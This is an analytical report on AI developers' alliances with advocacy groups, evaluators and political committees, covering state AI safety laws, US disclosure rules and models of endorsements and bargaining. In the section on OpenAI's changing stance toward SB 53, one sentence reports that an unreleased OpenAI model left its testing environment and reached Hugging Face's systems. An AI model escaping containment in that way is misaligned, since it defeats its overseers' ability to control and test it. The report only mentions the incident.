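# How AI developers' alliances with advocacy and safety groups shape leverage and accountability

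## What the alliances are, and what leverage and accountability mean

An alliance here is any arrangement, formal or informal, in which an AI developer and an outside group each supply something the other wants. The companies that build the most powerful AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, fund nonprofits, let outside researchers test their models and endorse bills that campaigners helped to write. Some of their executives also pay for election advertising. The outside groups get money, access or political help. These arrangements attract scrutiny because many of the groups also criticise the developers, and may do so less if they risk losing that support.

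One such exchange was behind SB 315, an Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a chemical weapon, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. The Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, backed the bill from its first version in February. In May, Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it.

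The Secure AI Project got the audit requirement it wanted in Illinois. Campaigners had won a similar rule in New York's RAISE Act but lost it during months of negotiation with industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In Illinois, trade groups objected again, arguing that certified auditors and settled safety standards did not yet exist. That argument is harder to make when two of the companies facing the audits have endorsed them. It is hard to know how much the endorsements mattered. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, so it might have passed without them, or they might be why the margin was so wide.

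OpenAI had a more pressing need for an alliance. In April it had endorsed another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability if they met basic transparency requirements. The sponsor called that bill "an initiative of OpenAI", and a lawyer at the research group LawAI called it a contender for the worst state AI bill ever. In May Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told the state senate that the company did not support the shield and had only been silent about it. Backing a stronger bill alongside a safety group made that retreat more credible. OpenAI also gained more uniform rules, since the Illinois law closely tracks those of California and New York. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that lawmakers put the three states' share of the US AI market at roughly 40%.

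The developers made only a modest concession. The auditor checks whether a developer follows its own plan but has no mandate to judge whether the plan is any good, as Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, acknowledged to Dougherty on the day of the signing. Legislators also amended the bill to meet concerns from Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and others, clarifying auditors' qualifications and protecting proprietary information, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. The agreement did not extend to Massachusetts, where Anthropic and OpenAI took different sides on a proposal for outside evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

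### The outside groups

Advocacy groups campaign for laws and policies. They offer developers credibility with legislators who distrust industry, and often an existing campaign operation. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, a critical account, reports that the advocacy group Encode commissioned a poll in Utah that found broad support for a safety bill, then used the results in mass text messages urging voters to press their representatives. In return for their help, advocacy groups usually want a concession, either a clause in a bill, a change to a product, or the company's public support. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, joined OpenAI in backing a California ballot measure on those terms.

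Safety research groups study how AI models could cause harm, and some also act as third-party evaluators, testing a developer's models or safety practices from outside the company. In spring 2026 the nonprofit METR measured an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and put its "time horizon" at 16 hours or more, meaning it could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. Fewer people would have believed the figure if Anthropic had published it, and METR needed access to a model the public could not use to produce it.

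Multi-stakeholder bodies bring companies, academics and civil society groups together to agree on common practices. The best known is the Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies founded in 2016. Companies gain expertise and help write the norms, and the other members get a chance to present their views.

Political committees spend money to elect or defeat candidates. They offer a developer deniability and advertising that might produce votes in a legislature. The main examples are Leading the Future, a committee that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman supports, and Public First Action, a group that Anthropic funds and that favours AI safeguards. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) gives the plainest disclaimer: "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI."

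Unions bring members, who vote and who work in places where AI companies want customers. The American Federation of Teachers, for example, has a $23 million partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in AI, which also gives the companies a way into classrooms.

### Leverage, accountability and drift

Leverage is the ability to influence another party's decision by offering or withholding something it needs. Much of it depends on the outside option, which is what a party can get if negotiations fail. In May 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte was offering mandatory transparency rules in exchange for a moratorium on state AI laws. Such a moratorium is a form of preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Before SB 315, safety advocates who refused the trade would have kept the transparency rules of California and New York. Now they would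 keep audits too, so a federal offer has to be better than state transparency rules and audits combined. Wisor told Transformer for *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* that advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books".

The logic is sound, but it assumes that advocates can block a deal they dislike. A strong outside option did not stop Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan from later introducing a bill that would freeze state AI laws for three years. More than 130 civil society groups wrote to congressional leaders asking them to reject it, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*.

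Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose a consequence. Under SB 315, a developer must give its audit report to the Illinois attorney general on request, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law therefore provides for explanation and judgment, but the fines are small relative to a large developer's revenue. Anthropic's revenue was running above $47 billion a year by late May 2026, so $3 million is a little over half an hour's revenue. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety plan would probably hurt it more than the fine.

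An agent acts on behalf of another party, called the principal. When Niedermeyer testifies to Illinois senators, OpenAI is the principal and Niedermeyer is the agent. Most allies are not agents. The Secure AI Project, for example, supported SB 315 for its own reasons, months before OpenAI did. Funding makes the distinction less clear, because a funder may come to expect a group to obey it as an agent would, while the group still considers itself independent.

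Drift is the gap that develops between what a principal wants and what its agent or ally does. In May 2026 the American Federation of Teachers urged schools to keep chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini out of elementary classrooms, even as its partnership with OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic continued. The companies presumably hoped for more support. For teachers, though, this drift is reassuring because it suggests that $23 million did not buy the union's silence.

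The opposite worry is co-optation, in which a critic loses its independence because it benefits from working with those it criticises. For example, an evaluator might soften a report to keep its access to new models. Co-optation is hard to prove from outside. A group that takes a developer's money and then supports the developer's bill may have done so because of the money or simply because it likes the bill, and the public record looks the same either way.

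### Accountable to whom

An alliance can make a company more accountable to some people and less accountable to others. The starkest example is SB 3444, which would have given the public some additional disclosure but made it much harder for people injured by an AI system to hold its developer liable in court.

SB 315 has a milder version of the same unevenness. It made developers more answerable to regulators and to their own employees, but did much less for everyone else. State officials can demand the full audit report, while the public gets a "high-level summary" on the company's website (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). The law forbids retaliation against employees who report safety concerns and requires an anonymous internal channel for them, but it gives private citizens no right to sue over a breach of the safety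 rules.

A union answers to members who pay dues and vote for its leaders, but many advocacy nonprofits answer only to a board and some donors. When such a nonprofit strikes a bargain with a developer, the people it speaks for may have no formal way to object, so other campaigners object instead. Campaigners also object to what companies do. In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Safety advocates, many of whom might have been expected to side with the company, were furious, saying that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised revisions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the company would rework the language on preemption. The blogger Zvi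 Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that Cimino had missed the central problem. The advocates had no formal power over Anthropic and could only withdraw their good opinion, which a company that presents itself as careful has reason to value. They could do that only because the draft leaked.

### The legal forms in the United States

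An outside group's legal form strongly affects what the group may do with a developer's money and how much the public learns about it.

A charity, or 501(c)(3) after the section of the tax code that defines it, may accept money from individuals and companies, and donors can generally deduct their gifts from tax. It may not campaign for or against candidates, and lobbying may not form a substantial part of its work. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025) explains the limits for charities that opt for a fixed cap on lobbying. They may lobby, free of tax, with 20% of their first $500,000 of spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the remainder, up to $1 million a year. A charity reaches that cap at $17 million of total spending. Charities report the names of large donors, generally those giving $5,000 or more, to the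 Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Those names are made public only for private foundations, which draw their money from a few sources.

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, has far more freedom. According to the IRS, it can lobby as its main activity and do election work as a secondary one. No numerical threshold defines "main". The IRS proposed clearer rules in 2013 but dropped them after a record volume of public comments, and spending laws have since barred it from writing new ones. These groups can take unlimited contributions. Since 2020 they have had to report only the amounts to the IRS, not the donors' names, though they must keep the names on file. Chung notes that unions and trade associations fall under much the same rules. Campaign Legal Center's *PACs, Super PACs and More* describes politically active groups of this type as vehicles for secret spending. The form also suits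 a front group, an organisation that appears independent but was created or is used by an undisclosed sponsor.

A donor can make a restricted gift, which a nonprofit may spend only on stated purposes. Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million on the condition that none of it goes towards electing a candidate (Anthropic, 2026). The condition does not stop the group from spending other donors' money on elections.

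A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), as the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains. Individuals, companies and unions may contribute, but foreign nationals, national banks and federal contractors may not, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. An AI developer that holds a federal contract therefore cannot donate to a super PAC, but its executives can donate their own money.

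Disclosure is also incomplete, because a super PAC can truthfully name a 501(c)(4) as its donor, and the public may not be able to find out who funded that group. The ban on coordination is weakly enforced, since Campaign Legal Center reports that the FEC has never fined a super PAC for working closely with a candidate. A traditional company PAC is much smaller and may solicit money only from people connected with the company. OpenAI stated in June 2026 that it had no such PAC and had given nothing to any super PAC.

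Ballot committees campaign on measures that voters decide directly. In California they generally face no contribution limits, according to Ballotpedia's *Candidate controlled ballot measure committee (California)*, so a developer can pay for a whole campaign in its own name, but disclosure rules make it hard to do so quietly. The state's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) requires a report within 10 business days of any contribution of $5,000 or more made outside the last 90 days before an election. Once a committee has raised $1 million, with at least $10,000 of it from one source, it must also file a list of its ten largest contributors, which the FPPC publishes. State law also requires disclosure of the true source of a contribution (FPPC, *Major Donor Committees*, 2020), which makes it harder to route money through an intermediary.

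### The exchanges

Seven kinds of exchange cover most of what passes between developers and outside groups.

| Exchange | What the developer supplies | What the outside group supplies | How accountability can suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Public support for the group's bill | Credibility with lawmakers and the press | A trusted name can distract from weak provisions |
| Bargaining | Concessions in the text, campaign money | An end to a rival campaign, a shared proposal | People outside the talks have no say |
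| Grants | Money, sometimes with restrictions | Research, training, reach | The group may go quiet about its funder |
| Access | Unreleased models, internal information | Testing skill and a result others will believe | The developer can cut off an unwelcome tester |
| Hidden sponsorship | Undisclosed money or staff time | A voice that appears independent | The public cannot tell whose view it is hearing |
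| Election money | Donations from the company or its executives | Advertising for or against candidates, deniability | The backer can disown the committee's conduct |
| Watchdog work | Answers and changes of course, usually under pressure | Scrutiny | Nothing happens unless the group finds out and can impose a cost |

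## How an endorsement moves influence between a company and a group

Companies and campaigners will spend weeks negotiating for each other's signatures on a single letter endorsing a bill. Few legislators have time to study a technical bill and very few voters will read one, so they judge it by who supports it.

An endorsement is good evidence for a bill only if the endorser would probably have stayed silent about a worse one. Suppose a legislator thinks an AI safety bill has a 50% chance of protecting the public, and a safety group endorses 80% of protective bills and 20% of the others. Out of 100 such bills, the group would endorse 40 of the 50 protective ones and 10 of the other 50. Since 40 of its 50 endorsements go to protective bills, an endorsement should raise the legislator's estimate to 80%. If the group endorsed every bill, the estimate should stay at 50%.

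Now suppose the legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has bought the group, and that a bought group endorses anything. On average the group now endorses 45 of the 50 protective bills and 30 of the others. Only 45 in 75 of its endorsements go to protective bills, so the same letter raises the probability to just 0.6. If *s* is the chance that the company has bought the group, the legislator's belief after an endorsement is

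$$\frac{0.8 + 0.2s}{1 + s}$$

Belief falls fastest when suspicion is low. A 25% suspicion that the group has been bought cuts belief from 0.80 to 0.68, which removes 40% of the endorsement's effect. Most ties fall well short of purchase, but milder influence also weakens an endorsement. If a grant led the group to endorse 35% of weak bills instead of 20%, its endorsement would raise belief to only 0.70.

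The company relies on the group's credibility, and each endorsement reduces it. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that the company has bought the group. A bought group always endorses and an independent one does so half the time, so one endorsement should raise that suspicion to 67%. If the group also endorses the company's next bill, the legislator's confidence in that bill rises to only 56%, and suspicion reaches 80%. A refusal remains fully informative because a bought group never refuses. When a suspected group declines to back its funder's bill, confidence in the bill drops to 20%, just as it would if the group had no funder.

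Suspicion can even make an endorsement count against a bill. A company has little reason to pay for support that a good bill would win anyway. If bought groups endorse only bills that protect nobody, the same 50% suspicion lowers the legislator's confidence in the bill from 0.5 to 0.4. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, modelled a similar reversal, in which an attack on a candidate improves a voter's opinion of that candidate, and argued that a rational voter could react this way.

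People can discount an endorsement only if they know about the group's tie to the company, so they can't do so when its funding is undisclosed. Voters could discount Common Sense Media's support for the Parents and Kids Safe AI Act, a California child-safety measure, because they could see that OpenAI was the group's partner.

### When the endorser is the company

Companies also endorse bills, and their endorsements can be useful even though they are plainly not neutral. Randall Calvert showed in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) that a rational decision maker can have good reason to seek out a biased source. As Myers (1998) explained in *When biased advice is a good thing*, this is because an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser is a warning that a neutral adviser cannot give.

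Suppose a legislator wants to know whether a bill is workable, meaning that developers could comply with it at a tolerable cost, and thinks the chance is 50%. A company that dislikes regulation endorses 40% of workable bills and 2% of unworkable ones, and opposes the rest. Its opposition is weak evidence, lowering the legislator's estimate to 38%, while its endorsement raises the estimate to 95%.

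Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argue in *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) that a listener should be persuaded only if the speaker seems to know the subject and either shares the listener's interests or has another reason to be honest, such as a penalty for lying or a good chance that someone will check. An AI developer knows better than almost anyone what a safety rule would cost it. Its interests differ from the public's, but if it says it can comply and is wrong, it suffers the consequences itself.

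When advocates win a developer's endorsement, they show that their bill is workable, but they also give people a reason to suspect that it is weak. If a company endorses 60% of weak bills and 20% of strong ones, its support should lower a legislator's estimate of the chance that a bill is strong from 50% to 25%.

Consulting both sides may not solve this problem for a legislator. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader choosing between a friendly adviser, who shares the leader's aims but knows less, and an informed adviser, who knows more but is more biased. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may have to stop consulting the friendly adviser to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader stops consulting the informed adviser instead. In AI policy, the friendly adviser would often be a safety group and the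 informed one a developer.

### SB 1047: a conditional offer

Both kinds of endorsement have occurred in California, on two bills by state senator Scott Wiener. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have made developers of models costing more than $100 million to train adopt safety plans and test for catastrophic risks. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. In California, a bill's outside sponsors have usually proposed it or helped draft it.

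In July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as it stood but would support it if legislators adopted all of its amendments. If they adopted only some, it "may or may not" support the result. The company's main objection was that the state could sue a developer for having an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred. Anthropic wanted the state to require companies to publish a plan and be honest about it, let them decide its contents, and hold them liable if a bad plan contributed to a catastrophe.

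Wiener amended the bill three weeks later. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Nathan Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists the changes, including dropping a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division and limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that Wiener acknowledged the changes did not cover everything Anthropic had asked for, and that experts who thought the amendments weakened the bill were dismayed. This is unusually good evidence of influence because Anthropic had stated its conditions for supporting the bill in a public letter before Wiener met some of them.

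Wiener got lukewarm support in return. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) sent Governor Gavin Newsom a letter, signed by its chief executive Dario Amodei, describing the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain. More usefully for Wiener, he also wrote that the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours".

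Other companies wrote to legislators opposing the bill. Google claimed that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI (The Markup, 2024). Meta objected to a "mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. On the same day as Amodei's letter, OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener opposing the bill, arguing mainly that Congress should regulate frontier models. Legislators would have expected all three letters from companies facing new rules, so the letters should have carried less weight than Anthropic's half-endorsement.

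The bill passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quotes his complaint that the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He was objecting to which models the bill covered. Anthropic had supplied good evidence that big developers could comply, but Newsom's stated reasons had little to do with whether they could.

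### SB 53: a narrower bill and a firmer endorsement

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI from a group of academics, who recommended in June 2025 that the state "trust but verify". Wiener based SB 53 on their report. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, also sponsored SB 53, this time with the Secure AI Project, which later campaigned for the Illinois law. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

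The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes legislators made to the bill "to address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits, which were to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also took contractors out of the whistleblower rules, and the committee noted that this leaves outside testers and auditors unprotected.

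Several of Anthropic's requests from 2024 turn up in the final text.

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after amendment | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| No Frontier Model Division | Division abolished, some powers moved to an existing agency | No new regulator |
| 15 days to report an incident, instead of 72 hours | Request refused | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| No whistleblower duties covering contractors | Duties eased | Contractors excluded |
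| No identity checks on cloud customers | Checks kept | No checks |
| Liability if a bad plan contributes to a catastrophe | Quality of the plan counts in judging "reasonable care" | No new liability |

The last row is the awkward one for Anthropic, which had called liability the core of its proposal in its July letter. In August Amodei warned that with transparency alone, companies could publish very weak plans and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". SB 53 goes further, since a developer that breaks its own plan can be fined, but a fine of at most $1 million adds little pressure on a company with over $500 million in revenue. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill anyway on September 8, three days after the final amendments.

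Anthropic may have concluded from the veto that a stronger bill would fail, or it may have been happy with a bill that was cheap to comply with. The company wrote that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. But it also asked for more, including a power for regulators to update the rules. Legislators had just deleted a similar power, so Anthropic is unlikely to have been behind that cut.

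OpenAI and Meta appear on neither the committee's list of supporters nor its list of opponents. In August, however, OpenAI (2025) urged Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. OpenAI had done both, so such a rule might have left it with almost no new duties. The final law contains a much narrower provision, which lets the state's emergency services office recognise federal rules that are at least as strict. Meta launched a super PAC that August to influence state AI legislation, according to *SB 53, the landmark AI transparency bill, is now law in California*. Two trade associations publicly opposed the bill, TechNet unless legislators amended it and the Chamber of Progress outright.

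Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025. OpenAI then told reporters it was "pleased", and Meta called the law "a positive step" (Fortune, 2025). Praise for a law that has already passed is almost no evidence of what a company thinks of it, because companies subject to a law will usually be polite about it regardless.

By August 2026 OpenAI's position had changed more substantially. According to Alex Goryachev (2026), it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training. The request ought to persuade because it was unexpected from a company that had lobbied to soften the law. But a month earlier OpenAI had disclosed that one of its unreleased models had left its testing environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had a reputation to repair, and it might have asked for tougher rules whether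 or not it thought they would work.

### Changing a bill's chances or joining a likely winner

Anthropic's endorsement probably did little to get SB 53 through the legislature. The Senate had already passed the bill 37–0, and the Assembly committee had approved an earlier version 10–0. Newsom's signature was less certain because he had vetoed the previous bill. But SB 53 followed the report he had commissioned, and Wiener thanked him for "working with us to refine the legislation" (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). He was therefore already likely to sign by September 8, when Anthropic endorsed the bill.

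Endorsements can seem more influential than they are because companies choose which bills to endorse. Suppose half of all bills will pass regardless of endorsements, and a company endorses 60% of those and 10% of the bills that will fail. About 86% of the bills it endorses will pass, compared with 31% of the others, even though its support changed nothing. The same selection could explain the Illinois votes.

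Much better evidence would be an undecided legislator or a member of the governor's staff who changed position after the endorsement and whose messages from the time mention it. An endorsement made before the first committee vote would also be stronger evidence than one made at the end. Lobbying records could show whether a company's staff worked to win votes or just issued a statement while its trade association lobbied against the bill. Comparisons between states would help too, especially where developers disagree, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in Massachusetts.

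A company can also shape a bill before endorsing it, and votes would not reveal that. Showing it requires comparing the company's dated requests with dated drafts of the bill. Both are public for SB 1047. For SB 53, *SB 53, the landmark AI transparency bill, is now law in California* reports that Anthropic's endorsement followed weeks of negotiation over the wording, but the company's requests from those weeks are not public. Without them, nobody outside the talks can tell whether, for example, Anthropic asked for the audits to be dropped or accepted the change to reach a deal with someone else.

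### Bootleggers and Baptists

Critics of these alliances have a standard explanation for why a company would want regulation, which comes from the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Some American communities banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers could hardly campaign in their own name, but the Baptists made the public argument for the bans. According to the Cato Institute's summary, Yandle concluded that "durable social regulation" develops when two very different groups both demand it. In a passage that the economics blog Cafe Hayek (2025) reprinted, he wrote that industry and labour want "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses".

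Anthropic and SB 53 fit this pattern up to a point. Safety groups made the moral case, and Anthropic supported a rule that would require its rivals to do things it was already doing. It was open about the commercial side, writing that without the law developers might cut back on safety to compete, and that the law would create "a level playing field". But the bootleggers gained because the ban closed their competitors, which SB 53 does not do. It exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from its heavier duties, and Anthropic pointed out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had similar safety plans. Trade associations complained that the bill was too lenient on small developers, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to drive those developers out of business.

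The theory explains the industry's behavior less well. If safety rules protected the leading developers, more of them should have supported SB 1047, but Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it.

The argument returned in a sharper form in late 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The essay proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the leading AI companies. The legislation would also let the government block risky training runs and make a developer with a much stronger new model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. That December, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for a regulator coming to serve the industry it is supposed to control.

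Sacks has a case. Assessments and testing cost roughly the same however large a company is, so they are a heavier burden for a new entrant than for Anthropic. A government that can block training runs could also block a challenger's. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September, but agreement among these rivals offers limited reassurance because they would all save money if the race slowed down. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would apply to whichever company had a much stronger model than its rivals, and Anthropic is one of the companies most likely to have one.

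Overlapping interests do not show that a rule is bad. Bootleggers profited from Sunday closing laws, but that does not establish whether the laws were wise. Large drug companies benefit when expensive clinical trials keep small competitors out, and the trials still show which drugs work. In the signalling model, if Amodei would have proposed this plan whether or not it protected the public, his support for it is no evidence either way, and a legislator's belief should return to 0.5. It should fall below 0.5 only if he would be more likely to propose a bad plan than a good one. Sacks would need to show that, and pointing to Anthropic's commercial interest is not enough.

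The same discount applies to Sacks. He had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture in October 2025, a few weeks after SB 53 became law. SB 53 is a light disclosure law, whereas Amodei's plan would let the government stop a company from training a model. A critic who makes the same charge against both gives legislators little help in telling them apart.

Capture would be easier to see in the details of the plan: who appoints and pays the evaluators, whether developers write the standards they must meet, and whether a newcomer could afford to comply. The evaluators inside companies deserve the closest look, because they would work every day alongside the people they were judging and depend on them for information.

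## Bargaining over a law: the California child-safety measure

Anthropic could only ask for changes to SB 1047 and SB 53, because Senator Wiener decided what went into them. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media went further, agreeing on the text of a law themselves and planning to put it directly to California's voters.

### From partners to rivals and back

OpenAI and Common Sense Media had worked together before. In January 2024 Common Sense announced a partnership with OpenAI to write AI guidelines and teaching materials for families, and to choose family-friendly versions of ChatGPT for OpenAI's online store (Common Sense Media, 2024). Sam Altman and James Steyer, who founded and runs Common Sense, presented it together on stage.

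Despite the partnership, Common Sense sponsored AB 1064 in 2025. This bill, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, dealt with companion chatbots, which California law defines broadly enough to include general assistants such as ChatGPT. It would have required a company to ensure, before offering a chatbot to a child, that the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm, violence or drug use. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*.

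Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025, writing that it could unintentionally lead to a total ban on children's use of these products. He promised to work on another bill the following year. He also signed SB 243, a lighter law by Senator Steve Padilla that requires chatbot companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Bauer-Kahan attributed the veto to industry lobbying. The veto message doesn't settle whether lobbying caused the veto, because a governor persuaded by lobbyists would still give a policy reason.

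Common Sense then filed a ballot measure, the California Kids AI Safety Act, on October 22. It would have barred children from some chatbots and banned smartphones during the school day. Families of children who suffered actual harm could have claimed $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times their actual losses, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office.

OpenAI filed its own initiative on December 5. *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025) copied SB 243 almost word for word, so it would have changed very little about how chatbots treat children. It added that legislators could amend the measure only by a two-thirds vote, and only in ways that furthered its purposes. It also provided that if voters approved both this initiative and the Common Sense measure, which it named, the one with fewer votes would be void. SB 243 was an ordinary law that a simple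 majority could strengthen the next year, and OpenAI's initiative would have made its protections much harder to strengthen. CalMatters reported that critics called the filing manipulative.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their measures on January 9, 2026, as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) called itself the author, but the law firm that had filed OpenAI's initiative submitted the merged text as an amendment to it. The filing doesn't show who drafted which clause. Common Sense gave up its proposed smartphone ban, its ban on children using certain chatbots, and its large damages. OpenAI accepted age checks, independent audits and limits on advertising to children, none of which were in its December text.

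### Why a deal beat a campaign

A simple bargaining model shows why both sides might prefer this to a fight. Suppose we rate child-safety laws from 0 to 100 by strictness. OpenAI's text is at 20 and Common Sense's is at 90, and Common Sense has a 60% chance of winning at the ballot. If it loses, the result is 20 whether or not OpenAI's measure passes, because SB 243 is already law. The expected result of a fight is

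$$0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 20 = 62$$

Now suppose a campaign costs each side the equivalent of 10 points. Fighting is then worth 52 to Common Sense, so it should accept any deal above that. OpenAI wants a low number, so fighting is as bad for it as a law at 72, and it should accept any deal below that. Both sides therefore do better with a deal between 52 and 72 than with a fight. The range is 20 points wide because a deal saves 20 points in combined campaign costs, which the two sides can share.

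Each additional 10 percentage points in Common Sense's chance of winning moves the whole range of possible deals up by 7 points, which is probably why OpenAI filed a measure that did so little. If Common Sense would have had a 75% chance with its initiative alone on the ballot, the range would have been 62.5 to 82.5, and a rival measure that cut the chance to 60% would have moved every possible deal 10.5 points in OpenAI's favour. The filing fee was $2,000. Steyer said in the January announcement that he did not want to "confuse voters with competing measures", which suggests that he took the threat seriously.

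Campaign costs are unlikely to be equal either. If a campaign cost Common Sense 30 points and OpenAI only 5, the range would be 32 to 67, and Common Sense might have to settle for a much weaker law. Common Sense needed 546,651 valid signatures by late June to reach the ballot. Uber, Lyft and other gig companies had spent $200 million on a successful California initiative in 2020. Steyer told reporters that if legislators passed a similar law quickly, it would "save us a lot of money", according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

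Some of OpenAI's reasons to avoid a fight were problems money couldn't fix. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, were suing the company, as were other families. A campaign would have meant months of advertising about those deaths. If that brought the damage from a fight to 25 points, OpenAI should have accepted a law as strict as 87. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust mattered for the company's "societal license to be able to operate".

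The legislature affected what each side could get without a deal. Newsom's veto weakened Common Sense's bargaining position by making a strict bill look unlikely, but his promise of a new bill meant that the group did not have to win at the ballot to get some of what it wanted.

A single scale of strictness leaves out the effect of requiring a two-thirds vote to amend the law. Suppose the deal sets strictness at 62, and a legislature able to amend it by simple majority would have an even chance of raising that to 80. Expected strictness would then be 71, so the two-thirds rule, by blocking the change, would lower it by 9 points. If legislators were instead just as likely to lower strictness to 44, the rule would raise expected strictness by 9 points. Common Sense had just watched the industry fight AB 1064, so it might have valued the rule as protection from lobbyists. But the rule would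 also make it easier for those lobbyists to block improvements.

### Who was not in the room

John Bennett, who directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI alone, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. Until then, child-safety and consumer groups had been lobbying together for strong laws. Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* lists Encode, Tech Oversight California and the Children's Advocacy Institute among the bill's supporters. Less than a month after the merged measure was announced, staff from Tech Oversight California and the Children's Advocacy Institute signed a letter against it.

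Bennett also thought it was bad tactics. He told KQED that advocates usually start with a very strong proposal and use it to negotiate with legislators. In the model's terms, Common Sense could still threaten a law at 90, and it traded that threat away before the legislature had made an offer.

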